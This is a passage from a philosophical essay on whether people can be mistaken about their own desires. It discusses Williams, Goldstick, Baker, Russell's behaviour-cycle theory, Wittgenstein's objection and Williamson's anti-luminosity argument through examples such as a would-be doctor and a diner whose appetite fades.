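Perhaps the man is wrong about himself, but about his reasons and not his desires. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and believes that his bottle of petrol contains gin. Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that this person has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if he drinks it, we can explain what he did just as we would if the bottle had contained gin.

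Williams decides against concluding from this that the man does have a reason. We talk about people's reasons partly to explain what they do and partly to say what it would be rational for them to do, and that conclusion would leave out the second purpose. So Williams proposes that a desire gives a person no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person wrongly believes that the action would help satisfy it. The drinker's desire for what is in the bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin doesn't depend on a false belief, but drinking petrol won't satisfy it.

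Williams therefore accepts that the man desires to drink what is in the bottle. The man's mistake, on his view, is to believe that he has a reason to drink it. Williams adds that people can also have reasons they don't know about, for instance because they are unaware of some fact. Descartes could accept this limit on self-knowledge without giving up anything he said about the will. It may also explain much of the appeal of the objective reading, since someone who shouts "You don't want to drink that!" at a man with a glass of petrol is probably telling him that he has every reason not to.

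### Whether anyone wants a means

Another way to deny that the hungry man wants the lump is to say that people never really want means. Suppose a woman sees a plastic apple in a bowl, takes it for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. We can explain her temptation by saying that she wants something sweet and believes the apple would be sweet. Adding a desire for the plastic apple seems unnecessary, and the simpler explanation also accounts for why she loses interest as soon as she touches it.

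Or take a prisoner who believes that a hacksaw will get him out. If he gets one and it is useless, he can't console himself that he at least got one of the things he wanted. If he escapes through an unlocked door instead, he isn't disappointed about the hacksaw. And he gets no more of what he wanted by escaping with a hacksaw than without one. This suggests that he only ever wanted to get out.

The argument is persuasive about what makes a person's life go well, since counting both the hacksaw and the escape would count the same benefit twice. It is weaker as an argument about what people want. The prisoner may think about hacksaws for weeks, bribe a guard to bring him one, and be disappointed when the parcel contains something else. His desire to escape and his belief about hacksaws explain this only because together they have made him want a hacksaw. His loss of interest when an easier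 way out appears doesn't show that he never wanted one, because an instrumental desire ends when the person stops needing the means.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of "want" that help explain the disagreement. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, for whatever reason. In a more robust sense, she wants only what she is genuinely attracted to. The prisoner probably wants the hacksaw only in the behavioural sense. The hungry man seems to want the lump in both senses, since his mouth waters when he looks at it.

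The view that nobody wants means would not help the critic of Descartes much. If the man wants the lump only to stop feeling hungry, then on this view his statement that he wants it would be false even if the lump were cheese, so mistaking chalk for cheese would not be what made it false. Everyone who has claimed to want a hammer or a train ticket would have made the same mistake, so it is more likely that the view is too strict about the word "want".

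### Why getting the lump doesn't satisfy him

If the man did want the lump, and got it, one might ask why he complains. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, have an answer, though they developed it for a different case. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing stands between her and the refrigerator, and she stays where she is. Many philosophers hold that if someone wants to drink milk, she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where she drinks milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that Millie is a counterexample:

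1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would get her a drink of milk.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes it is the only milk she can get.
4. So she wants to drink milk, but has no desire that drinking just any milk would satisfy.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that Millie may want only to drink *fresh* milk and have spoken loosely. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer by comparing her with two people at a party in London who say that they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits, and if someone presses her, she has to take it back. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, so he has nothing to take back, although he could have been more specific. Millie is like Yannick, because it can be true both that she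 wants milk and that she wants fresh milk.

An objector could still borrow a distinction from the philosopher David Braun, who thinks that a speaker can *say* something false while *asserting* something true. Millie would then have said falsely that she wants milk while asserting truly that she wants fresh milk. Even if this is right, only her sentence would be false, and we would have no reason to think that she is confused about her desire.

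On this account, the man in the kitchen can truly say "I want that" even though eating the lump would satisfy his desire only if it were cheese. He gets exactly what he said he wanted and is left unsatisfied, so his complaint is no evidence that he spoke falsely. Unlike Millie, who knows what is wrong with the milk, he mistakes the chalk for cheese. His desire also differs from hers in that nothing could satisfy it, because a piece of chalk can't be cheese. But like her, and like almost everyone, he has said much less than all that he wants. A student who says she wants to be a doctor presumably doesn't want to be one who never sees a patient, and she may be right about her desire without having thought of that.

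### Wanting as lacking what one needs

David Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, defends a theory on which we can very easily be wrong about what we want. On this theory, a thing wants whatever it needs and lacks, and what it needs depends on what makes a thing of its kind good. A rusting gear wants oil, a thirsty geranium wants water, and a person who is short of protein wants protein, all in the same sense. Wanting, on this view, is not a state of mind. Unlike gears, people can know what they want, act on that knowledge, and partly determine what they will want by choosing how to live.

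People can then be wrong about whether they lack something or whether they need it. Naveen thinks she wants vitamin D, but her levels are fine, so she needs it without lacking it. Roberta thinks she needs more arsenic in her diet to be healthy. She does lack it, but she doesn't need it. Sarah is short of protein and doesn't know it, so she has a want she is unaware of. If Hunter is right, neither infallibility nor self-intimation is true of wants, and introspection is a poor way to find out about them.

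The hungry man lacks the chalk and doesn't need it, so he doesn't want it. Hunter can also explain why he reaches for it, which was the difficulty with Archelaus. The man believes that he wants the chalk, and people act on such beliefs. But a belief that moves someone to reach for chalk does what a desire does, and Goldstick (2023) argues in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?* that a belief of this sort can be a desire.

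An obvious objection is that people want a second scoop of ice cream without needing it, and need exercise without wanting it. Hunter answers that everybody needs a little joy at times, and that someone who says he doesn't want to exercise may mean only that he wishes he didn't need to. The answer about ice cream is charming, but the one about exercise is hard to believe. Williams assumes that a person can have no interest in getting something he needs, even after thinking it over and without any false belief. Most people would say that this person doesn't want what he needs, but Hunter has to say that he does.

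Hunter also admits some sympathy for the suggestion that "want" has several senses and that the theory describes only one. That seems right, and it means the theory doesn't refute Descartes, who was talking about acts of will. Gears and geraniums don't perform those, and a person can know what she is willing without knowing how much vitamin D is in her blood.

### Where the error stops

Suppose, though, that the critic is right and the man doesn't want the lump. Then he has misjudged his own desire because he misjudged the lump. A belief that one wants a means can be false because it rests on a false belief about the world. To avoid the error, he needed to look more closely at the shelf, and introspection would not have helped.

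His first premise is still true. If someone tells him about the chalk, he will put it down and keep looking for cheese. But he may want cheese only as a means too. If he wants it because he thinks it will make him feel better, and it will in fact make him ill, then on the objective reading he doesn't want cheese either. The same can happen whenever someone wants one thing for the sake of another. Suppose the student wants to be a doctor solely to please her father, who has changed his mind and now hopes she will take over the family shop. She is still right that she wants to please him, but on the objective reading she doesn't want to be a doctor, and she may keep thinking she does until she graduates.

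If she wants to please him for its own sake, she can't be wrong about that desire in this way, because it doesn't depend on any belief about what pleasing him will bring about. She might be mistaken about an ultimate desire in some other way, but the chalk example is no reason to think so.

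## A mistaken belief about an end, and whether the belief creates the desire

Suppose that medicine has never attracted the student, and that she would not have thought of it herself. But her family has called her the future doctor so often that at eighteen she sincerely believes she wants to practise medicine for its own sake. She knows what doctors do, so unlike the man who took chalk for cheese, she is mistaken only about her own desires, not about the thing she says she wants.

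Because of this belief, she takes chemistry, helps at a hospital on Saturdays and applies to five medical schools. A stranger watching her would say she wants to be a doctor. If wanting something mostly means pursuing it, the stranger may be right, in which case her belief is also true.

### How a belief could be a desire

Goldstick defends this conclusion with an argument that we can set out in four steps:

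1. To desire a result is to be in a state of mind that disposes one to take means to it, though a stronger desire may outweigh the disposition.
2. A belief that one desires a result can dispose one to take means to it.
3. So a belief that one desires a result can itself be a desire for it.
4. When it is, the belief is true.

The first step is the motivational theory of desire, and the student illustrates the second. The third sounds odd because philosophers usually give beliefs and desires separate roles. Desires set a person's goals, and beliefs inform her about how to reach them. Goldstick compares the two to the blades of a pair of scissors, and asks why one state of mind could not play part of both roles. The student doesn't have to believe and desire the same thing for one state to do this. She believes that she has a certain desire, and she desires to be a doctor.

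Goldstick first raised the idea in a note to *Interests*, and only as a question. If someone's belief that she desired a result led her to seek it in the way a desire does, wouldn't she then desire it? Another note in the article helps explain why "in the way a desire does" matters. Someone carrying a valuable dish may think about the damage she would do by letting go, become nervous and drop it. Her belief led to the breakage, but she didn't want to break the dish, because she had no general tendency to do things she thought would break it. The student does have a tendency of this kind. If one medical school turns her down, she tries another, and if she learns she needs physics, she signs up for it.

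In the 2023 article, Goldstick used the idea to explain why people seem unable to be wrong about being in pain. On this account, pain is a bodily sensation that the person minds, so it includes a desire for things to be different in the place where it hurts. Goldstick mentions ten dying patients whose doctors had lobotomized them to treat their pain. Afterwards they said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. Goldstick doubts that a sensation is what we call pain if the person feeling it doesn't mind it. Suppose a woman has an immediate sense that her foot hurts. Her belief can dispose her to seek relief, so it can be the desire for relief that pain requires.

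This may not be enough for pain, since a desire for relief is not itself a sensation. But the argument is more convincing for the student than for the woman with the sore foot, because the student's belief is only about a desire.

Goldstick defends infallibility only for beliefs that people hold immediately, without having reasoned their way to them. Many soldiers wounded at Anzio in the Second World War denied that they were in pain. Goldstick imagines medical experts persuading such men that they are in pain after all by lying to them about their nervous systems, and says that this sort of belief would not be a significant counterexample. This limit may not exclude the student. She also took other people's word for what she believes, but she may have stopped relying on their word years ago and now simply find herself believing it. The second step of the argument doesn't depend on the source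 of the belief anyway, since Goldstick says that a belief that one desires something can lead to action "no matter how ill founded" it is.

The argument's other limit is that it shows only that the belief can be a desire, not that it must be one. Someone who believes she wants to be a doctor, but does nothing about it although nothing stands in her way, is still wrong. Many are like that, so people can be wrong about their own desires even if the argument is sound. The argument counts only against the assumption that a person must be wrong about her aims if her family talked her into believing she had them.

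### Beliefs about the thing wanted

Humberstone (1987), in *Wanting as Believing*, had already proposed that desires are beliefs about the thing wanted, not about the person who wants it. It is hard to say which beliefs they are. Wanting something can't be believing that it is morally good or ought to happen, since people want many things without believing that about them. Nor can it be believing that one will be happy if it happens. In an example Humberstone borrows from J. Gosling, an ailing parent gives up pleasures to pay for the children's education. The parent wants the children to do well after the parent's death, but doesn't expect to be there to enjoy it. Humberstone suggests that the desire is closer to a belief that it would be nice if the children did well, as long as "nice" doesn't mean that the parent will feel good about it.

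If the student's family has convinced her that it would be nice for her to be a doctor, then on Humberstone's view they have given her the desire, and she is right when she reports it. They may instead have convinced her only that she *wants* to be a doctor. Humberstone would have to treat this as a belief about one of her own beliefs, and it could easily be false. Only Goldstick's argument offers a way for it to be true. A real family would probably convince her of both at once, which makes it hard to say whether they have misled or persuaded her.

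Goldstick's proposal can't cover every desire, however. A thirsty dog wants water, and presumably has no opinions about what it wants.

### Why means are different

The argument is weaker when someone is wrong about a means. Suppose the student says, "I want to study medicine because it will please my father". Her belief may make her study, but it can't make him pleased. So on the objective reading of "want", the belief can't make itself true.

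On the motivational reading, she does want to study it, but she can be wrong about the reason she gave. In *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, Cox (2020) discusses Jane, who wants to exercise because she wants to keep her health and believes that exercise will help. According to Michael Smith, Jane's desire to exercise is just that other desire and that belief, suitably related. Cox argues that the usual case for this view fails but a different argument supports it. If Smith is right, Jane can't acquire this instrumental desire just by believing that she has it. She must also want to be healthy and believe that exercise is a means to health, and this desire and belief must explain her exercising. If she actually goes to the gym hoping to meet someone, believing that she goes for her health doesn't make it true.

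When someone wants something as an end, they have no further goal to be wrong about. Cox quotes Hume's example of a man who says he exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful. If someone asks him why he hates pain, he can't give a reason.

Even so, wanting medicine "for its own sake" implies that the student would still want it if it brought her nothing else. Her belief can make itself true only if it makes this true as well.

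### Taking the rewards away

Suppose the student learns, one after another, that medicine will not bring her approval, good pay or status. The table shows what one would expect her to do if medicine is her end, and what one would expect if it is only a means to those three things.

| What she learns | If medicine is her end | If it is only a means to approval, pay and status |
|---|---|---|
| Her family no longer cares what she does | She still applies, perhaps less cheerfully | She still applies, for the pay and the status |
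| Doctors' pay has also collapsed | She still applies, if she can live on it | She still applies, if the status is worth the work |
| People have also stopped admiring doctors | She still applies | She loses interest |

Only the last row separates the two hypotheses. If she imagines just the first change and finds that she would still apply, she may conclude that medicine is her end when she has only discovered that she likes money. Even the last row isn't conclusive. A woman whose end is medicine might give it up because she wants something else more, such as to feed her children. Another might carry on without medicine being her end, out of habit or for a fourth reward that she hasn't imagined away.

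The student who began with no interest in medicine has only her family's word that she wants it for its own sake. She believes them, so she expects to carry on when the approval, pay and status have gone. If her belief is firm enough, it may keep her going without those rewards. She will then behave like someone whose end is medicine, and on Goldstick's argument medicine is her end.

### Wanting to get whatever one wants

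She may have another motive, though, which none of these changes would remove. Almost everyone wants to get what she wants. Perhaps the student reasons as follows, though not in so many words:

1. I want to get the things that I want for their own sake.
2. Practising medicine is one of those things.
3. So I want to practise medicine.

If this is how her belief moves her, she wants medicine only because she thinks getting it would be a case of getting what she wants. Her desire for medicine is real, but instrumental, or at best a realizer desire. She still doesn't want medicine for its own sake, so her original belief is false. She is in much the same position as the hungry man, except that her false belief is about herself rather than about the lump.

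The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar doubt about one of Smith's proposals. According to Smith, the belief that I would want to give money to poor countries if I were rational tends to make me want to do so for its own sake. But perhaps I only want to do what is rational, and see giving money as a way of doing that. The two desires feel much the same, so I can't easily tell by introspection which one I have.

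The best reply is that a desire can usually move someone to act without a further desire. A thirsty woman who wants water drinks it. She doesn't also need a desire that her desire for water be satisfied, and if she did, she would presumably need a third desire to make her act on the second, and so on without end. If a belief can motivate action as a desire does, it may not need a further desire either. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, suggests how a belief might do this. Rational people tend to adopt the attitudes that they think it would be coherent for them to have. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that rain makes the road slippery, tends to believe that the road is slippery without needing a desire to be logical. Similarly, someone who believes that she wants to be a doctor may start to plan for it without a separate desire to get what she wants. Baker allows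 that such a desire might also be a cause, since an action can have more than one sufficient cause.

Her desire for medicine can depend on a belief and still be ultimate. The student may want medicine because she believes that she wants it, but Sober's definition of an instrumental desire requires a belief about what medicine will get her. If she found out where the belief came from, she might lose both the belief and the desire, but a person can lose an ultimate desire too.

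The objection may be right about some people and wrong about others. Suppose a hypnotist offers to replace the student's wish to be a doctor with an equally strong wish to be an accountant, one that she would be much more likely to fulfill. If all she ultimately wants is to get whatever she wants, she should accept. If medicine is her end, she has a reason to refuse, because she would never become a doctor. Some people in her position would probably refuse for that reason, and the objection doesn't apply to them.

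### Pursuit without pleasure

People who want something usually not only pursue it but also enjoy the thought of it and find their minds returning to it. The student may study hard because she believes she wants to be a doctor, yet take no pleasure in the thought of a hospital ward and spend chemistry lessons thinking about her guitar.

On several theories of desire, she then doesn't want to be a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Galen Strawson's argument that we can conceive of creatures who feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act, and that these creatures would seem to have desires. If so, a disposition to act can't be essential to desire, though pleasure may be. T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of something keeps occurring to a person in a favourable light. According to *Desire’s Own Reasons*, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy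 Schroeder hold that a person desires something if her brain's reward system treats it as a reward. A belief about what one wants may well not produce any of the feelings, thoughts or reward responses that these accounts describe.

An everyday sense of "want" also fits the objection. In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus describes a hungry person who studies a menu to find out what he wants. He has put cost and nutrition aside and is trying to work out which dish will satisfy him. He can get this wrong, and may regret his choice. In this sense, the student could believe that she wants medicine, act on the belief for years, and be wrong the whole time.

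Goldstick could reply that pleasure and attention usually accompany desire without being part of it. Baker cites work on addiction as evidence that motivation and feeling can occur separately, and people do pursue some things they barely enjoy. The belief may also produce some of the other signs of desire. For example, a girl who thinks of herself as a future doctor will notice a news story about medical schools, and a rejection letter will disappoint her.

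This reply works only if pursuing something is enough for desiring it. But some philosophers point out that believing something is one's duty can also move a person to act, even when she has no wish to do it. One way to keep such beliefs from counting as desires is to require some disposition to pleasure as well, but this would also rule out the student's belief if it brings her no pleasure. So Goldstick has to do without the requirement, and should then probably admit that a sense of duty can be a desire too.

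It seems better to say that she is right in one sense and wrong in another, as Heathwood's distinction between behavioural and robust wanting suggests. Goldstick similarly claims only that we can't be wrong about pain in *some* senses of the word. But people who wonder whether they really want to be doctors already know that they are applying to medical school. They are more likely to be asking whether anything about medicine attracts them, and Goldstick's argument can't show that it does.

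### Believing that one does not want something

Suppose the family has also convinced the student that she doesn't want to be a musician, although she does. Believing this doesn't end her desire. She still slows down outside guitar shops and finds reasons to sit in on other people's rehearsals. Although believing that they want something can give someone a new disposition to pursue it, believing that they don't want it may not remove a disposition they already have.

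Goldstick treats the belief that one is *not* in pain separately, relying on the meaning of the word "pain". A language could have a rule that nothing counts as pain unless the person is aware of it, and then nobody could be in pain without knowing it. We could adopt a similar rule for "desire", but people would still act on wishes they didn't know they had, and we would need another word for those wishes. Goldstick doesn't recommend such a rule, and remarks that our grandmothers surely never doubted that people can fall in love without realizing it.

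Shoemaker's view would close the gap if it were true. As Cox explains it, Shoemaker thinks a person who has a desire, and is rational and intelligent enough, thereby believes she has it, because the belief is just the desire together with those abilities. This reverses Goldstick's inference from the belief to the desire. Cox says philosophers widely reject Shoemaker's view, though he thinks a qualified version has better support than they suppose. Even if it is right, it applies only to people who are rational enough, and the student's family may have made her less rational on this subject than on others.

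Some denials of desire are less mistaken than they sound. As *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* observes, someone who says that she doesn't want to go to work may mean only that she gets no pleasure from it. If pressed, she would agree that she wants to go in order to pay the rent. But when Alston's jealous mother denies wanting to hide her daughter, she means that she has no such motive, and she is wrong.

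This matters for claims about ends because people often combine them with denials. If the student says, "I want medicine for its own sake, and I don't care what my father thinks", her belief may make the first half true but leave the second false.

### How much she wants it

A person can also want something much less than she thinks. On the usual account, she wants one thing more than another if she is disposed to choose it when she can't have both and everything else is equal. On Goldstick's argument, the student has *some* disposition to pursue medicine, but it could be weak. If she would give up medicine the first time a band asked her to go on tour, she may be right that she wants to be a doctor but wrong that she wants it more than anything.

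Goldstick could answer that a belief about the strength of a desire can also affect what a person does. Baker has worked this idea out in detail. Baker thinks there is often no exact fact about what a person wants most before she decides. How strongly she wants something depends on how she is disposed to act and how intensely she would feel about it, and neither gives a precise ranking. An experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) gives this some support. They offered people two bets, each worth about four dollars on average but with different maximum wins and losses. People tended to choose one of the bets but often bid more for the chance to play the other, so it is hard to say which they really preferred.

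Baker compares a person in this situation with a judge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that where the law is indeterminate, a court's verdict partly determines what the law is. Bailiffs, police and other judges act on the judge's verdict, so it becomes law even if she thinks she is only reporting what the law already requires. Similarly, a student torn between medicine and music may conclude that she wants medicine more. She then plans for medicine at the expense of music, and makes herself revise when she would rather play. Being disposed to do such things is part of wanting medicine more, so her conclusion helps make itself true.

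Baker's claim is in some respects more modest than Goldstick's. It is about the strength of a desire, and Baker says it doesn't make anyone infallible, because people sometimes fail to do what they judge they have reason to do. In the ideal case, a person's belief about how strong her desire is helps give it that strength. In other cases the belief is false at first and becomes true as she acts on it, imagines it and tells people about it. This second case probably fits the student better. Her belief may have been false at fourteen and become true by twenty-two. In some experiments, a false belief about a past choice changed people's later preferences, which suggests that this can happen.

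Baker's claim is broader in another respect, because it extends to instrumental desires. A woman deciding whether to work extra hours can't easily calculate how far the extra money would improve her health, her security and her children's education. She may instead judge how much she wants the money and act on that judgement. Baker admits that the woman's desire for money may then be out of proportion to the things she wants it for. This can happen because her judgement affects how hard she works for the money without changing what it will buy.

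Baker also explains why people don't notice that they are doing this. When they ask themselves what they want, they feel as if they are finding out something that was already true, as a judge may feel when settling an open case. So the student can't tell by introspection whether she discovered her desire to study medicine or created it by believing she had it.

If the student learned that her belief had created the desire, it isn't clear how she could keep believing that she has it. Baker considers an objection that Rae Langton made to a related theory. Imagine that God tells you it will rain tomorrow if you believe it will, and will stay dry if you believe it won't. Whichever you believe will be true, but you have no evidence for either. Baker concedes that someone who knew her desires were indeterminate in this way would have to be a little irrational to reach a conclusion about them, but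 adds that people are quite capable of that. Few people will face this problem, because they would first have to accept what Baker calls "an arcane philosophical thesis" about the strength of desires. The student is more likely to learn only that the idea came from her family. By then she may have been a doctor for ten years, and she can ask herself whether she has liked it.

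## Hunger: Russell's account of desire, and appetites that fade

A woman who has been a doctor for ten years and is still as restless as she was at eighteen may begin to doubt that medicine was what she wanted. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell defended a theory on which her doubt is reasonable. He thought that a person wants whatever would end her restlessness, and that she may have no idea what that is. He started from hungry animals, because we can judge what they want only from what they do.

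### What ends the restlessness

A hungry dog can't settle. It goes to places where it has found food before, sniffs about, and hurries to eat whatever it finds. After a big enough meal it lies down and perhaps goes to sleep. Most people would say that hunger is something in the dog's mind that makes it behave like this. Russell thinks this detour through the mind is unnecessary, and uses the word "hunger" for the pattern in the behaviour itself. He generalizes the idea in three definitions:

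1. A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and goes on until it does, unless death, an accident or another behaviour-cycle interrupts it.
2. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing a period of rest.
3. An animal *desires* that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts.

None of this requires the animal to think about its goal. A bird building its first nest can't be foreseeing the chicks, so it must have a separate impulse to do each thing as it comes. Russell thinks people are much the same, and he calls desire in this basic form "a push, not a pull". An uncomfortable feeling before lunch makes us fidget and notice the smell of cooking, and we may head for food for some time before we say to ourselves, "I am hungry." Someone deep in a book can eat without noticing.

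Russell calls a desire conscious when the person who has it holds a true belief about its purpose, and unconscious otherwise. By definition, nobody can be wrong about the purpose of a conscious desire, but someone with a false belief about her desire may be just as sure that it is conscious. To be right about her desire, she has to know what will stop a certain discomfort, and Russell says that "only experience can show" this. She learns it as she learns which tablets cure her headaches. People are seldom wrong about hunger, because they have eaten so many meals. Russell expects more mistakes about sexual desire among people who have rarely or never satisfied it. He adds that civilized people have to suppress many impulses, so they never find out what acting on them would be like.

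Suppose a clerk is sure that he wants a promotion. For two years he has slept badly, stayed late at work and read every notice of a vacancy. He gets the promotion, sleeps well for a week, and is then as restless as before. Later his older brother, who has always treated him as the slow one of the family, asks for his advice about money, and the restlessness goes away for good. On Russell's theory, the clerk had wanted his brother's respect. He had never had it, so he had no chance to learn that it would end his restlessness.

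The clerk need not have hidden anything from himself. Russell thinks that much of what people call self-deception is ordinary error of this kind. We have an impulse to hurt people we hate, so we come to believe that they are wicked and that punishment will reform them. His evidence is that criminal law has always been harsher than it would have been if its makers had really wanted to reform anyone. Yet he says that most people who think about punishment have no more need to hide their vindictive impulses from themselves than to hide the exponential theorem. They have never studied their own conduct from outside, which he considers the only way to find such impulses. Alston's jealous mother could likewise be mistaken without deceiving herself.

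Russell doesn't deny that the clerk also came to want the promotion. He thought that believing one desires something often *causes* a desire for it, whereas Goldstick argues that the belief can *be* the desire. Russell calls a desire caused by such a belief a secondary desire. In his example, a man's first impulse when his lover jilts him is revenge. He is too vain to admit how badly she has hurt him and thinks himself too humane for revenge, so he decides that he wants to travel round the world. He finds the East disappointing. When he hears that someone has jilted her too, he believes that he feels sincere sympathy, but the tropical islands suddenly delight him.

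A secondary desire differs from an instrumental one. The clerk doesn't believe that a promotion will win his brother's respect, so on Sober's definition he doesn't want the promotion as a means to that, and he may well want it for its own sake. His belief that he wanted a promotion was false at first and became true later, but all that time he overlooked the desire that was keeping him awake.

### The punch in the stomach

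In *Philosophical Remarks*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines wanting to eat an apple and losing his appetite when someone punches him in the stomach. The punch ends the behaviour-cycle. If the purpose of a cycle is whatever ends it, the punch is what he originally wanted, which is absurd.

Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell had used a very similar argument in 1913 against William James's theory of knowledge. Russell imagined setting off for the next street, hoping to find his dog there, and accidentally falling into a coal-cellar that the dog had also fallen into. He finds the dog, but he hadn't known where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else. The fall still ends the search, but nobody would conclude that Russell had wanted to fall into a cellar.

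Russell's definition allows for accidents, and he could say that the punch was one. He defines an accident as a case where purely physical laws take over, as when an animal falls off a cliff. Griffin replies that we often can't recognize an accident until we know what the person wanted. When a bottle slips from a man's fingers, it is an accident if he wanted a drink, but not if he wanted to drop the bottle. The same difficulty arises when one behaviour-cycle interrupts another. A woman walks to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple. Until the last moment, she may move exactly as if she had wanted an apple all along.

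Another defence relies on the word "tends". The purpose of a cycle may be the result that cycles *of that kind* usually have, and searches for apples don't usually end in a punch. But to use this test we must first identify which cycles are searches for apples, and on Russell's theory we can do that only by seeing how they usually end. The test also gives strange results for people who usually fail. A police force that rarely catches anyone would count as wanting criminals to escape. People who try to build perpetual motion machines have never succeeded, so what their efforts tend to produce isn't what they want.

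Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, offers a better repair, based on a distinction between three things that can happen to a desire. It *ceases* if it goes away for any reason. It is *satisfied* if the person gets pleasure or relief, and *fulfilled* if the thing she wanted comes about. The punch makes the desire for an apple cease without satisfying it. So a defender of Russell can add two conditions to the definition:

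- The result must bring pleasure or relieve the discomfort.
- The discomfort must have led the person to do something that caused this relief.

The first condition excludes the punch. The second excludes a stranger who secretly puts a drug in her coffee that makes her happy.

This answers the objection about the punch, but Wittgenstein had a deeper one. People sometimes say they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. On Russell's theory this makes no sense, because if the pear satisfied them, a pear was what they wished for. The clerk can likewise say, "I wanted the promotion, and it didn't satisfy me." If a desire is for whatever would fulfill it, he was right from the start about what he wanted, and wrong only about what would make him content. Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein and thinks no repair can save Russell's theory from this objection. The theory also can't easily explain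 desires that lead to no behaviour, such as a wish to reach Paris from far away in ten minutes and at little cost.

A defender could give up the idea that behaviour alone fixes what an animal wants. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, think a desire has the function, perhaps a biological one, of bringing about a certain result. A dog that never finds food can then still want food, because the function of hunger is to get dogs fed. A punch in the stomach doesn't feed the dog, so it doesn't satisfy its hunger. This version keeps Russell's main point against Descartes, because nobody can discover the biological function of a state just by being in it. It is harder to apply to the clerk, since presumably no desire evolved to secure promotion in an insurance office.

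Part of Russell's view survives even if Wittgenstein is right about what desires are. Baumann observes that "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me" sounds paradoxical, unless the speaker means only that one apple won't be enough. A rational person who believes she wants something also believes getting it would be satisfying to some degree. That seems right about apples but is less clear for the ailing parent who wants the children to do well after the parent's death, unless "satisfying" means no more than "worth choosing". Where the connection does hold, someone who learns that a thing won't satisfy her has a reason to reconsider whether she wants it.

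So Russell's definition doesn't work for desires in general. It works best for discomfort that has no obvious object, when people feel that something is missing and have to guess what. Descartes could accept that this happens, since he thought that a disturbance in the body can make us sad without our knowing why. He would classify the clerk's restlessness as a passion, but insist that the clerk knew what he was *willing* when he applied for the job.

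### The last moment of an appetite

Russell thought people rarely make mistakes about hunger. But hunger is a problem for self-intimation, the thesis that a person who has a desire knows that she has it. The argument comes from Timothy Williamson, who in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996) names Descartes as someone who thought that nothing in one's own mind is hidden. *Disjunctive Luminosity* (Johnson 2021) explains that Williamson calls a condition luminous if a person is in a position to know that it obtains whenever it does. Luminosity is a weaker claim than self-intimation, because someone may be in a position to know that she is hungry without having considered the matter. If hunger isn't luminous, people can't always know that they are hungry.

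Williamson's example is a person who feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. Appetites can fade just as gradually. Suppose a woman sits down to dinner ravenous and eats slowly for an hour, until she is full. Throughout the meal she pays close attention to whether she wants to go on eating. We can number the seconds from *t*0 to *t*3600, or use shorter intervals if a second seems too long.

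1. At *t*0, she wants to go on eating.
2. At *t*3600, she doesn't.
3. At every moment, if she wants to go on eating, she knows that she does.
4. At every moment before the last, if she knows that she wants to go on eating, she still wants to at the next moment.

These four claims can't all be true. She wants to eat at *t*0, so by (3) she knows it, and by (4) she still wants to eat at *t*1. By (3) she knows that too, so by (4) she wants to eat at *t*2. Repeating this reasoning up to *t*3600 implies that she wants to eat then, which contradicts (2). The story guarantees (1) and (2), so either (3) or (4) is false. If wanting to eat is luminous, (3) should be true, since she is attending to the question the whole time. Williamson concludes that (3) is false.

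The case for (4) is that her appetite and her confidence that she has it both barely change in a second. Suppose she wants to eat at *t*3000 but no longer wants to at *t*3001. She has nearly the same confidence at both times, but at *t*3001 it is misplaced. A belief so close to error seems too unreliable to count as knowledge. In *Are We Luminous*, Srinivasan defends (4) by combining a requirement that knowledge be safe from error with an empirical assumption about how human beliefs work, and says that similar stories should work for almost any other condition that people have thought luminous.

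The argument resembles an ancient puzzle, the sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so it seems one could remove every grain and still have a heap. Williamson denies that he is relying on this trick. His reason for (4) is that knowledge must be reliable, which doesn't depend on "want" being vague. Even if we make the word more exact, and say that she wants to go on eating if and only if she would accept another forkful, she will still have trouble telling the last second at which she would accept one from the first at which she wouldn't.

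### Rejecting the fourth premise

Critics who want to save luminosity usually reject (4). *Luminosity Regained* (Berker 2008) claims that the argument succeeds only if a person's condition and her beliefs about it can differ radically, even when she reflects as well as anyone could. No defender of luminosity would accept that. If Shoemaker is right that a rational person's belief that she has a desire is not a separate state from the desire, the diner's belief and her appetite may end together, so that at *t*3000 she wants to eat and knows it, and at *t*3001 she neither wants to nor thinks she does. *Selim Berker'in aydınlık-karşıtı argümana itirazı* (Öztürk 2024) presents Berker's objection as a dilemma in which (4) depends on either a sorites premise or too strict a safety requirement.

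Berker's objection makes it hard for Williamson to convince someone who already believes desire and belief are so closely connected, but it doesn't show that they are. The diner's desire and belief would have to match to the second, which is a lot to expect of someone wondering whether she can eat more.

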